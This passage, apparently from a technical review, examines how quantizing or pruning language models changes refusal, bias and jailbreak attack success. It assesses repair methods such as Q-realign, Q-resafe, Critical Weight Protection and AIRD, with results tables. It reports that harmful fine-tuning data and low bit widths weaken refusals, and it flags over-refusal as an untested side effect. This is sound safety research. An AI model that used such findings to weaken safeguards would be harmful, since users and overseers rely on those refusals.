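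This test can't be used to rank the eight languages, because requests in different languages also differ in topic and in the country they concern. By Qwen3-8B's labels, stereotypes were more common at 1 bit than at 4 bits in every language. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* compares languages and reports that safety scores change less in English than in the others.

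Turning on reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before answering, roughly halved Qwen3.6-27B's stereotyped answers, based on the smaller judge's labels. It made almost no difference to Gemma-4-31B, which gave 18 stereotyped answers out of 480 at 4 bits with or without reasoning.

Ferrara attributes the contrast between short and open-ended tests to differences in margin. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, which should give refusals a wide margin, but they rarely train models to avoid volunteering a stereotype, so that margin should be narrow. Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error. At 4 bits, a decision with a margin of four standard deviations of that error would almost never flip, but the same decision would flip 2% of the time at 3 bits and 16% at 2 bits. A decision with a margin of one standard deviation at 4 bits would already flip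 16% of the time, rising to 31% at 3 bits.

This account would explain why some behaviours look stable until they suddenly fail, as BBQ answers did between 4 and 3 bits in Rath and Maliakkal's models. But Ferrara did not measure margins. The account also assumes that the same amount of noise reaches every behaviour, and Wu and colleagues' result suggests it does not.

The two studies' BBQ results also differ. Rath and Maliakkal's models got much worse at 3 bits, while Ferrara's results barely changed even at one bit. Ferrara's model is newer and about four to seven times larger. Its 4-bit and 2-bit files also keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision, so the "2-bit" file averages 2.8 bits per weight. The one-bit file uses a different method that keeps the whole model at a single precision, so it does not simply continue the same series.

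### Different abilities measured on the same builds

The next table lists only cases where researchers measured several abilities on the same compressed models, because comparing one study's refusal results with another's maths results would mix different models, formats and tests. A dash means the study has no comparable figure.

| Compressed model | Knowledge, reasoning or quality | Refusal or safe replies | Other behaviour |
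|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from 4 to 2 bits (Ferrara) | nearly unchanged | about 98% at both | biased continuations 13.5% → 23.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B at one bit (Ferrara) | knowledge 95.2% → 87.7% | about 98% | BBQ still about 97% correct |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K (Kadadekar) | BERTScore +2.4 points | −12.3 points | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2-bit AQLM (Kharinaev and colleagues) | safety knowledge −14.1 points | −4.0 points | – |
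| Llama-2-7B, attention pruned to 20% (Hasan and colleagues) | knowledge −0.8, maths −1.5 points | average refusal +8.5% | – |
| Four small models with layers removed (Dhoka and colleagues) | maths at most 7% of its original score | 66–97% → 29–51% | function calls at most 5% of original score |

Compression sometimes damages other abilities more than refusal. Refusal held up better than knowledge in Ferrara's one-bit build and in the 2-bit AQLM build, and better than maths after layers were removed. In Qwen2.5-7B's Q2_K build, however, refusal fell while quality rose. A developer therefore cannot estimate refusal from scores for knowledge, maths or quality, or estimate those scores from refusal.

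Maths is plausibly the most fragile ability, because it requires long chains of tokens and Dutta and colleagues found high flip rates on it. The table and the BBQ results suggest that, among behaviours instilled by tuning, withholding judgement and avoiding bias in longer text can be more fragile than refusing a blatantly harmful request. This evidence comes from a handful of models, and most refusal tests use requests that a well-tuned model refuses by a wide margin. Behaviour on less clear-cut requests can change more, as it did on Kaya's jailbreak prompts.

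The evidence on instruction following and truthfulness is weaker. Quantizing the attention cache destroyed most of Qwen-2.5-7B's ability to follow instructions, but the model may have stopped producing coherent text altogether. Kadadekar measured truthfulness on the same builds as refusal, but the two judge models agreed on only 73.8% of the truthfulness labels, compared with 91.1% for AdvBench refusals. Labels this uncertain would make small changes in truthfulness hard to detect.

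### Whether tuned models lose more capability

Safety tuning could make a model harder to compress, for example by storing additional behaviour in weights that the model also needs for other tasks. None of the studies above tests this, since none compares the capability of safety-tuned and untuned versions of the same model before and after compression.

In the closest comparison, however, quantization reduced accuracy less in a model with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests in general, than in its base version. *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025) tested both versions of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. With 3-bit GPTQ and AWQ, the tuned version lost about 5% on maths and code, while the base version lost as much as 10%. With two other quantization methods, the tuned version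 lost little on general tasks, while the base version lost more than 5%. Dutta and colleagues observed flips in both chat models and their untuned counterparts, so large numbers of changed answers can occur without tuning.

A result from one diffusion model may not carry over to ordinary chat models, and instruction tuning does not isolate the effect of learning to refuse. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to tune one base model twice on the same instructions, once with refusal examples and once without, and then compress both versions the same way.

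## Quantization methods that preserve refusal

Most quantization methods are designed to preserve a model's output on ordinary text, so any protection for refusal is a by-product. Several research groups have tried to protect refusal deliberately, by changing the quantity the quantizer minimizes, keeping selected weights at 16 bits, or training the model to tolerate rounding.

### Why the usual objective does not protect refusal

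GPTQ and similar methods minimize ‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖², the squared difference between a layer's original and quantized outputs on the calibration text. As with pruning, if the text contains no harmful requests, errors in weights that matter mainly for such requests add almost nothing to this difference.

Adding harmful requests to the calibration text helps, but the size of an error is still a poor guide to its consequences. Some quantizers compare output probabilities instead, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose the original model gives a refusing first token 55% and a compliant one 45%, and the quantized model swaps these probabilities. The divergence is only 0.02, but with greedy decoding the reply changes from refusal to compliance. Now suppose that on a harmless prompt the most probable word drops from 90% to 70% and a synonym gains the difference. The divergence is 0.12,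 almost six times as large, yet the model still picks the same word. A quantizer that minimizes average divergence would prioritize reducing the second change.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares several objectives for post-training quantization (PTQ) on Llama-3.1-8B. All builds in the table store weights and activations in 4 bits and differ only in the objective the quantizer minimized.

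| Objective | Output error | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | 7.23 | 68.3 | 62.6 |
| Squared error | 0.437 | 8.37 | 62.2 | 57.2 |
| KL, all tokens | 0.449 | 8.28 | 62.3 | 58.0 |
| KL, most probable tokens | 0.457 | 8.29 | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| Contrastive alignment loss | 0.456 | 8.41 | 62.7 | 60.1 |

The build with the smallest output error had the lowest SafetyBench score. SafetyBench tests safety knowledge rather than refusal, so the comparison shows only that a small output error does not guarantee good answers about safety.

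### Contrastive alignment loss

The last row of the table uses the objective that Wee and colleagues propose. It compares the build with two 16-bit models, the tuned chat model and the pretrained base model from which developers made it:

*L* = KL(*p*_tuned ‖ *p*_build) − *α* · KL(*p*_base ‖ *p*_build).

The first term pulls the build towards the tuned model and covers only the 500 tokens to which the tuned model assigns the highest probabilities. The second term pushes the build away from the base model. It covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two models, where tuning presumably had the most effect. Within each set, the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The main experiments use *α* = 0.75.

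A simplified case with two possible tokens shows what the loss rewards. Suppose the tuned model gives a refusing token 70% and a compliant one 30%, while the base model gives them 20% and 80%. If the build refuses with probability *r*, the loss is, apart from a constant,

−0.55 log *r* + 0.30 log(1 − *r*).

The coefficients come from 0.70 − 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.55 and 0.30 − 0.75 × 0.80 = −0.30. The loss is −0.17 at *r* = 0.7, where the build matches the tuned model, and −0.63 at *r* = 0.9, and it keeps falling as *r* approaches 1. It can therefore be lower for a build that refuses more often than the model it is meant to copy. Wee and colleagues argue that a version with *α* = 1 and all tokens included is smallest when the build matches the tuned model exactly, but in this example that version also keeps falling as *r* approaches 1.

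In practice, the quantizer has little room to follow the loss that far. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns a matrix *T* for each layer, using the identity

*WX* = (*WT*)(*T*⁻¹*X*).

Without rounding, *T* cancels out and the output stays the same, so optimizing the loss can only change which rounding errors occur. Kaya's results suggest that this can matter, since errors of the same size changed refusal by different amounts. Restricting the second term to 500 tokens also keeps the method stable. At *α* = 1, perplexity was 8.43 with the restriction and over 69,000 when both terms covered all tokens.

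The calibration text is 128 Wikipedia samples with no harmful requests. On this text, the tuned and base models differ in everything tuning changed, including style and format, so the second term is not specific to safety.

The next table gives SafetyBench accuracy, then average accuracy on 11 general tests, both in percent. Wee and colleagues use the new loss to train the matrices of OSTQuant, an existing method.

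| Model | Original | GPTQ | OSTQuant | Contrastive alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 / 68.0 | 36.6 / 36.5 | 57.5 / 65.3 | 60.1 / 65.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 / 62.3 | 35.7 / 32.6 | 48.9 / 60.2 | 49.7 / 59.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 / 68.7 | 36.9 / 29.9 | 66.5 / 67.0 | 66.8 / 66.4 |

The GPTQ models are a poor baseline because rounding their activations to 4 bits made them unusable, with perplexities between 61 and 5,025. Compared with OSTQuant, the new loss function raised SafetyBench scores by 2.6, 0.8 and 0.3 points, but lowered general accuracy by 1.1 points on Llama-2-7B and 0.6 on Qwen2-7B.

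The largest gain is also probably somewhat overstated. Wee and colleagues tried five values of *α* on Llama-3.1-8B and reported the best result in the main table. The SafetyBench scores ranged from 58.1% to 60.1%, with no clear trend as *α* changed. All five beat OSTQuant's 57.5%, so some improvement on this test is likely, but it may be closer to 1 point than to 3.

The evidence on refusal itself comes from one model, Qwen2-7B. In a jailbreak test on AdvBench, Wee and colleagues report that their method had the best combination of attack success and SafetyBench score. They leave weight-only quantization, which most builds for personal computers use, to future work.

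### Q-realign

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, start from a model that has already lost refusals. A company fine-tunes a safe chat model for its own task, the fine-tuning weakens refusal, and the company then quantizes the result. Q-realign uses the quantization step to restore what fine-tuning removed:

1. Run 500 harmless and 500 harmful requests through the chat model as it was before fine-tuning, and average each layer's activations over the tokens of each request.
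2. Fit a linear classifier to these averages at each layer. Its score, *w* · *h* + *b*, is positive for activations *h* that look harmful and negative for those that look harmless. On requests held back for testing, the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time at every layer.
3. Quantize the fine-tuned model layer by layer on 50 harmless and 150 harmful requests, with a different objective for each kind.

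On harmless requests, the quantizer minimizes the usual difference between the outputs before and after quantization, ‖*Wh* − *Ŵĥ*‖², where *ĥ* is the quantized activation. This protects the skills the company trained for. On harmful requests, it minimizes

*λ* log(1 + exp(−(*w* · *ĥ* + *b*))),

where *λ* sets the importance of this part. Leaving out *λ*, a harmful request with a score of −2, on the harmless side of the boundary, costs 2.13. The cost falls to 0.69 at the boundary and 0.05 at a score of 3. The quantizer therefore moves harmful requests back to where the original chat model would have placed them.

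One quantization method restores refusal by learning how to scale weights against activations and where to clip each matrix's largest weights. Ordinary 8-bit rounding barely changes refusal, so the repair probably comes mainly from the clipping, which changes weights more than rounding does.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with harmful examples mixed in. A classifier then labelled the models' replies to AdvBench requests. PTST, the strongest alternative to Q-realign on average, leaves the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adds it back when people use the model. The Q-realign models use 8 bits for weights and activations, while the PTST models are unquantized.

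| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Attack success, no defence (%) | PTST (%) | Q-realign (%) | MMLU, no defence → Q-realign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 48.4 → 47.6 |
| 5% | 40.4 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 48.0 → 47.2 |
| 10% | 44.2 | 15.0 | 8.7 | 48.3 → 47.8 |
| 20% | 51.0 | 19.6 | 11.0 | 47.9 → 47.3 |

The method also worked on two other models fine-tuned with 10% harmful data. Attack success fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, while their MMLU scores dropped by 2.3 and 1.5 points, respectively. These reductions in attack success are far larger than the shifts from ordinary 8-bit quantization. They also go beyond the correlations in earlier sections, because researchers deliberately changed the activations and the behaviour changed with them.

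With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the combination closest to a laptop build, the repaired Llama-2 fulfilled 13.6% of harmful requests and scored 45.4% on MMLU. Users would lose about 3 points of accuracy and some of the protection. When Tan and colleagues lowered the share of harmful requests in the calibration set from 75% to 50%, attack success at 8 bits rose from 8.7% to 15.8%. When the set contained only harmful requests, the model's replies became incoherent.

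That last result points to a weakness in the objective, which does nothing to keep replies to harmful requests coherent. A classifier would probably not count nonsense as harmful. Tan and colleagues did find more refusals after the repair, but they counted them by searching for listed phrases, and the list includes words such as "legally", "creativity" and "positivity" that a compliant reply could also contain. Having people label a few hundred replies would show how much of the improvement is real refusal.

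### Critical Weight Protection

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* proposes keeping the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and rounding the others to 4. To find them, the method measures how strongly the model's loss on a set of examples reacts to each weight *θ*. The sensitivity *I*(*θ*) is the squared gradient of the loss, averaged over 128 examples. The score for safety is

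SafeScore(*θ*) = *I*_safe(*θ*) − *β* · *I*_general(*θ*),

where *I*_safe comes from AdvBench, *I*_general comes from ordinary instructions, and *β* is normally 1. A similar score for fairness uses pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Its loss is the gap between how well the model predicts the two. The method adds the scores and keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits.

Subtracting general sensitivity from safety sensitivity can make the method round weights in a questionable order. For example, a weight with a safety sensitivity of 4 and a general sensitivity of 1 scores 3, while one with a safety sensitivity of 5 and a general sensitivity of 9 scores −4. The method would round the second weight first, although rounding it by the same amount should hurt safety more.

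The researchers tested the method with AWQ on three models. The table shows the percentage of safe replies on MultiJail, a set of harmful instructions in several languages.

| Model | Language | Original | GPTQ | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
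| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9 | 15.3 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 87.1 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

The 4-bit models lost more safety in Korean and Arabic than in English, by up to 16.5 points. With protection, all three models were safer in these languages than the unquantized originals, and Llama's rate of safe replies rose by more than 50 points.

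Preserving weights cannot by itself explain such an improvement. A build that shares 60% of its weights with the original should behave more like the original, which gave safe replies to only 15.2% of the Korean requests. The remaining rounding errors could shift refusal, but the largest shift Kaya measured in an ordinary 4-bit build was 16 points. The set-up may also have differed. MultiJail labels replies as safe, unsafe or invalid, so a change in software or chat template that made fewer replies invalid could raise the safe share. Running the original model in the protected build's software would test this.

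The gains on English attack tests were smaller. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 instructions that a model should decline, Llama's attack success rate was 6.1% for the original model, 6.0% with AWQ and 4.3% with protection. The corresponding rates were 5.4%, 8.0% and 6.6% for Gemma, and 3.2%, 3.6% and 3.3% for Qwen.

The fairness scores changed little, with or without protection. CrowS-Pairs contains 1,676 pairs of English sentences, and an unbiased model would prefer the more stereotyped sentence half the time. Gemma preferred it in 60.9% of pairs at 16 bits, 62.6% with AWQ and 61.6% with protection. The corresponding figures were 65.1%, 64.3% and 64.6% for Llama, and 62.0%, 61.9% and 60.3% for Qwen. On MBBQ, which measures stereotyped answers in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish on a scale where zero is unbiased, AWQ changed each score by at most about 0.01.

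One larger change was on Jigsaw, which tests whether a model recognizes toxic comments about different groups. Gemma's overall score fell from 0.490 to 0.417 with AWQ, and protection raised it to 0.481. But guessing would score about 0.5, so even the original Gemma could not do the task.

Protection is also expensive. If the rounded weights take 4.5 bits each, the average is

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 11.4 bits per weight,

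without counting a record of which weights are which. An 8-billion-weight model would take 11.4 GB, compared with 4.5 GB for plain AWQ and 8.5 GB for an 8-bit build. In the same tests, the safe-reply rates of LLM.int8() builds stayed within about 1 point of the originals in English and 4 points in Korean and Arabic. Someone who only wants the original's behaviour can get close to it with a smaller file.

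Keeping a smaller share of weights at high precision may be enough to preserve refusal. With 20% of Llama's weights at 16 bits, or about 6.8 bits per weight on average, attack success on Do-Not-Answer was 4.8%. SafetyBench accuracy fell from 76.5% for the original model to 73.8%.

The scoring formula may not matter much either. The researchers also tried the scoring rule from Q-resafe, a method for repairing quantized models. Compared with the new rule, Q-resafe's rule gave lower attack success on Do-Not-Answer and higher attack success on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful prompts, at all three protected shares they tested on Llama. A further control that kept a random 60% of the weights would show how much any scoring adds.

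### Safety tuning that anticipates rounding

Developers can also prepare a model before anyone compresses it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, add a short stage after safety tuning that tests how the model behaves when its weights move slightly. It picks a random direction *v* in the space of weights, measures the safety loss *f* a small distance *β* away on either side, and estimates the gradient as

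*g* = (*f*(*θ* + *βv*) − *f*(*θ* − *βv*))/(2*β*) · *v*.

If the loss is 0.8 on one side of the current weights and 0.6 on the other, the weights move towards the side with the lower loss. Repeating this lowers the average loss in the region around the weights. Rounding also moves the weights a short distance, so it should do less damage to a model whose loss stays low throughout that region.

Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then 10 of these refinement steps. Refinement changed all layers in one version and, in another, only the four layers where noise or rounding raised the safety loss most. The table shows attack success on HarmBench and average accuracy on 11 general tests as percentages.

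| Model | Attacks, 16 bits | Attacks, 4-bit weights | Attacks, 4-bit weights and activations | Accuracy, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10.7 | 21.0 | 25.7 | 65.3 |
| After safety training | 6.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 62.7 |
| Refined, all layers | 6.7 | 6.7 | 14.0 | 63.0 |
| Refined, four layers | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 62.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training, which lowered attack success with 4-bit weights from 21.0% to 9.0%. It also reduced the damage done by rounding from 10.3 points to 2.3. This fits the idea that stronger safety tuning gives refusals a wider margin. Accuracy at 4 bits fell by 2.6 points.

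The refinement steps added little. Judging by the rates, the test probably used 300 requests, so the drop from 9.0% to 6.7% is a difference of seven requests. Refining the four supposedly critical layers did not lower this rate.

The weight-noise tests give a stronger reason for doubt. Refinement is meant to protect the model against small random changes to its weights. With fairly strong random noise, however, refining all layers left attack success at 12.0% and perplexity at 21.71, so refinement had evidently changed the model very little.

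A tiny change can still affect a 4-bit model by pushing some weights across the boundary between two quantization levels. In support of this, when Liu and colleagues used two pruning scores to choose other layers to refine, attack success with 4-bit weights was 11.3% and 13.7%, although the 16-bit models performed almost identically. The differences at 4 bits may therefore come from slightly different rounding errors rather than more robust refusals. Quantizing many copies of the model, each with an equally small random change, would show how much the attack success rate varies by chance.

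On Qwen2-7B, rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered the attack success rate from 29.7% to 27.7% before any extra training. At 4 bits, the rate was 8.7% after safety training and 7.7% after refinement, a difference of three requests.

### Why broken builds need their own category

All these comparisons are valid only if the quantized model still writes sensible replies. If it does not, its attack success rate depends almost entirely on how the classifier labels its replies.

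| Broken build | Evidence that it is broken | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, SmoothQuant | 99.8% invalid replies | 100% on two attack tests |
| Qwen2-7B, 4-bit weights and activations | perplexity 3,232 | 0% (HarmBench classifier), 72% (Llama Guard), 100% (refusal phrases) |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Q-realign with 4-bit weights and activations | 28.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% | 2.9% |

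In *Preserving Fairness and Safety*, the Gemma build's replies on MultiJail count as invalid, but the paper's two attack tests have no invalid category, so the build appears to fulfil every harmful request on those tests. The researchers attribute the build's failure to extreme activations in Gemma's type of network and exclude it from their later analysis.

The Qwen2 build could be cited as evidence of perfect safety or total collapse, depending on which of the three classifiers a reader trusts. Tan and colleagues likewise call the 2.9% figure for their broken build meaningless. Reporting the share of invalid replies alongside the other rates would prevent both mistakes.

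### Training with simulated rounding

In quantization-aware training, the program keeps a precise copy of each weight but computes the model's output with the rounded one. If the rounded values are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.12 acts as 0.10. If a training step raises the precise copy to 0.13, the weight acts as 0.15. Most small changes to the precise copy don't change the rounded value, which would leave the training algorithm no basis for adjusting the weight, so programs usually calculate each update as if there were no rounding.

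Whether the model keeps its refusals depends on the training data. If the data include harmful requests paired with refusals, training can correct cases where rounding would have made the model comply. If the data contain only ordinary tasks, nothing in the training objective protects refusal.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety* reports that earlier work consistently finds that quantization-aware training weakens safety. It cites two studies for this, but the first version of one, by Kharinaev and colleagues, tested only post-training methods. A fair test would train one model twice on the same data, with and without simulated rounding, and then repeat both runs with refusals added to the data. This would separate the effect of rounding from that of further training.

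Companies already ship models made this way. Apple's 2025 technical report describes a model with 2-bit weights for the company's own devices. A refusal test for such a model has to use the 2-bit version. Training has fitted the higher-precision copy of the weights to work after rounding, so testing that copy would reveal little about what users get.

### Costs and over-refusal

The methods differ more in what they require than in how long they take. The table lists the data and computation each method needs for models with 7 to 8 billion weights. A dash means the paper's main results include no number.

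| Method | Extra models and data | Computation | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive alignment loss | the pretrained base model; 128 Wikipedia samples | 26 minutes on a data-centre card, 4 more than OSTQuant | 4 |
| Q-realign | the chat model before fine-tuning; about 1,000 requests for the classifiers and 200 for calibration | 1.4 hours and 7 GB of memory, or 40 minutes on a fast gaming card | 8 in the main tests |
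| Critical Weight Protection | 128 examples from each of four data sets | – | about 11.4 |
| Perturbation refinement | 800 safety examples | 19 minutes of safety training and 2.5 of refinement | 4 |

Someone who downloads a chat model can use Critical Weight Protection without any other model. The contrastive loss also needs the base model, which some developers do not release. Q-realign suits companies that fine-tune a model themselves and still have the version they started from.

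None of the four papers tests for over-refusal in its main measurements. This is a serious gap because each method could make a model refuse too much. The contrastive loss can reward more refusal than the tuned model shows, Q-realign pushes requests that resemble harmful ones towards refusal, and the protected Llama builds gave far more safe replies than their original. Multiple-choice accuracy would not reveal the problem. Si and colleagues' pruned Mistral-7B refused about twice as many harmless prompts as the original, and the safe prompts in XSTest would be enough to detect a change of that size.

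The results also come from the teams that proposed the methods. *Preserving Fairness and Safety* comes closest to an independent check by reimplementing Q-resafe's scoring rule, but it covers only that part of the method, on one model.

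## Restoring refusal after compression

Someone who downloads an already compressed model cannot choose a safer compression method and has to repair the model instead. The main repair methods still need the original model. Q-resafe trains the compressed model on the original's replies, Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD) uses the original's refusal direction, and Hierarchical Safety Realignment (HSR) copies back some of the original's weights. A device that can hold only the compressed model therefore cannot run these repairs.

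### Attack success before the Q-resafe repair

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first measured how much safety Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B lost under four quantization methods. It treated AWQ as training-free. The other three methods also train the model, so the training data can change its behaviour. AQLM includes a fine-tuning step, LLM-QAT trains the whole model with simulated rounding, and QLoRA freezes the quantized weights and trains an *adapter*, a small set of added weights.

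The next table gives the percentage of AdvBench attacks that succeed against Llama-2. All versions except the one in the first row have 4-bit weights. The obedience examples contain nothing openly harmful, but they teach the model to follow every instruction.

| Model | Ordinary chats | 10 obedience examples | 10 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fine-tuned at 16 bits | – | 68.2 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
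| AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 | 93.8 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 | 95.7 |
| After Q-resafe | 1.8 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 14.1 |

Before any fine-tuning, the original model fulfilled 0.3% of the requests. The first row shows that harmful training data accounts for most of the increase, even without quantization. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the quantized models fulfilled 21 to 35 percentage points more of the requests than the unquantized model. There is no 16-bit comparison for fine-tuning on ordinary chats, so the rise from 0.3% to between 17% and 42% could come from fine-tuning, quantization or both.

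Bit width mattered less than the method until it fell below 4. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2 with ordinary chats as the training data:

| Bit width | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | After Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 41.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 bits | 17.4 | 18.5 | 16.9 | 42.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 bits | 29.5 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 67.3 | 5.9 |
| 2 bits | 38.6 | 40.1 | 36.9 | 82.0 | 12.4 |

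The steep rise below 4 bits agrees with other audits, but the 8-bit results do not. Chen and colleagues report 19.2% for LLM.int8(), a format that barely changed refusal in Abbas and colleagues' tests. The test prompts may explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues tested the fine-tuned builds with a standing instruction to always do what the user asks, but they describe the prompts for models without fine-tuning as designed to produce safe replies. If the original model had the safer prompt, the change in prompt caused some of the apparent damage.

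The paper's headline figure for 4-bit AWQ, 42.4%, should also be compared with a different baseline. It comes from an attack that changes how the model samples tokens, and under the same settings the original model fulfilled 25.1% of requests, not 0.3%. Averaged over the six sampling settings tested, quantization raised the rate from 24.6% to 36.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that AWQ is less safe than AQLM, but they compare AWQ under this attack with AQLM under plain requests. In the table above, which uses the same test for both, they are about equal at 4 bits.

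### How Q-resafe retrains a build

The repair has four steps:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and the build. Mark the original's reply as preferred and the build's reply as rejected.
2. Score each weight by how much it matters for the replies, and select the top 60%.
3. Train the build to make the preferred replies more probable, changing only the selected weights. Repeat the scoring every 1,000 steps.
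4. Round the changes to the build's low-precision format and add them to its weights.

For a prompt *x* with preferred reply *y*₁ and rejected reply *y*₂, the training minimizes

*L* = −log σ(*β* log(π(*y*₁|*x*)/π₀(*y*₁|*x*)) − *β* log(π(*y*₂|*x*)/π₀(*y*₂|*x*))).

π is the probability the build gives a reply during training, and π₀ is the probability it gave before the repair. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how far the build has to move to lower the loss. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the preferred reply by 30 and lowers that of the rejected one by 70, then with *β* = 0.01, the value Chen and colleagues used, the term in brackets becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. Such large changes are possible because a reply's log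 probability is a sum over all its tokens.

This loss rewards similarity to the original model rather than refusal itself. If the original model answers a question and the compressed model refuses it, training on the pair teaches the compressed model to answer. That should limit over-refusal, but Chen and colleagues report no test on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The score in step 2 is

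|*w* × *g*|,

where *w* is the weight and *g* is the gradient of the loss, averaged over the prompts. It estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 3 scores 0.6, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1 scores only 0.05.

Each change is the product of two narrower matrices, as in an ordinary adapter, which usually leaves far fewer parameters to train. The size of the reduction here is unclear because the paper gives the width of these matrices as 2,048 in one place and 128 in another. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a width of 2,048 would require training as many parameters as the full matrix contains.

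### What the selection of weights contributes

Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights the repair could change. The table gives the results for a 4-bit Llama-2 trained on ordinary chats, with quality measured on MT-Bench.

| Share of weights updated | Attack success (%) | GPU hours | Quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no repair) | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
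| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Changing every weight gave the highest quality and the lowest attack success, so selecting weights saved time but did not better protect the model's general ability, which is its stated purpose. Chen and colleagues cite the 42.2% in the first row as proof that selection is critical, but that row describes a model with no repair. The proper comparison would be updating a random 60% of the weights.

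Preference training alone seems to account for most of the drop in attack success. Direct preference optimization without any selection lowered attack success to 1.5% for the LLM-QAT build and 2.4% for the QLoRA build. Q-resafe reached 1.6% and 2.4%, but took 1.2 GPU hours per build, compared with 9.6 and 3.8 for direct preference optimization. Supervised training on example replies was less effective, leaving attack success at 12.4% and 26.9%.

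The repaired builds also scored higher on MT-Bench than the 16-bit original, which got 6.65. The repair evidently made them better at chat in general, so the higher scores are not evidence that it left other behaviour unchanged. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, the repaired 4-bit Llama-2 scored 69.7%, compared with 71.4% for the original and 63.9% for QLoRA. Attacks on Gemma-7B succeeded 10.1% of the time after the repair, close to the original's 9.2%.

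### Data and memory costs of Q-resafe

Wee and colleagues object that Q-resafe needs additional curated data and is limited to weight-only, mixed-precision quantization, which loses some of quantization's efficiency gains.

The repair does need prompts and a training run, but the two models write the replies and the method labels them automatically. Ordinary chat prompts were enough to lower attack success to 1.8%. The repair also worked on LLM.int8(), which rounds activations as well as weights, lowering attack success from 19.2% to 5.2%.

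One variant can fairly be criticized for using mixed precision. For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the selected weights at 16 bits, which lowered the average rate under the sampling attack from 36.4% to 25.0%, close to the original model's 24.6%. If they selected their default 60% of weights, the resulting model is about as large as one made with Critical Weight Protection, and larger than an 8-bit model. The trained version is meant to keep all its weights in the low-precision format.

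Even so, adding a rounded change to a rounded weight can give a value between two levels. If the levels are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.10 plus a change of 0.02 gives 0.12. The program must then round again, which can erase the change, or store the two parts separately, which takes more memory. Chen and colleagues list 3.5 GB for the repaired 4-bit Llama-2, compared with 2.8 GB for QLoRA and 12.6 GB at 16 bits. These sizes are doubtful, because the same 2.8 and 3.5 GB appear for Gemma-7B, which takes 17.1 GB at 16 bits and so should need about a quarter of that, 4.3 GB, at 4 bits.

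### Amplifying the refusal direction

AIRD is much cheaper than retraining. Chhabra and Khalili designed it for pruned models, after finding that pruning often moves the refusal direction. They take the direction *r* from the original model and edit two matrices in the layer where they found it, the ones that write the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Each matrix *W* becomes

*W* + *α* *r* *r*ᵀ *W*,

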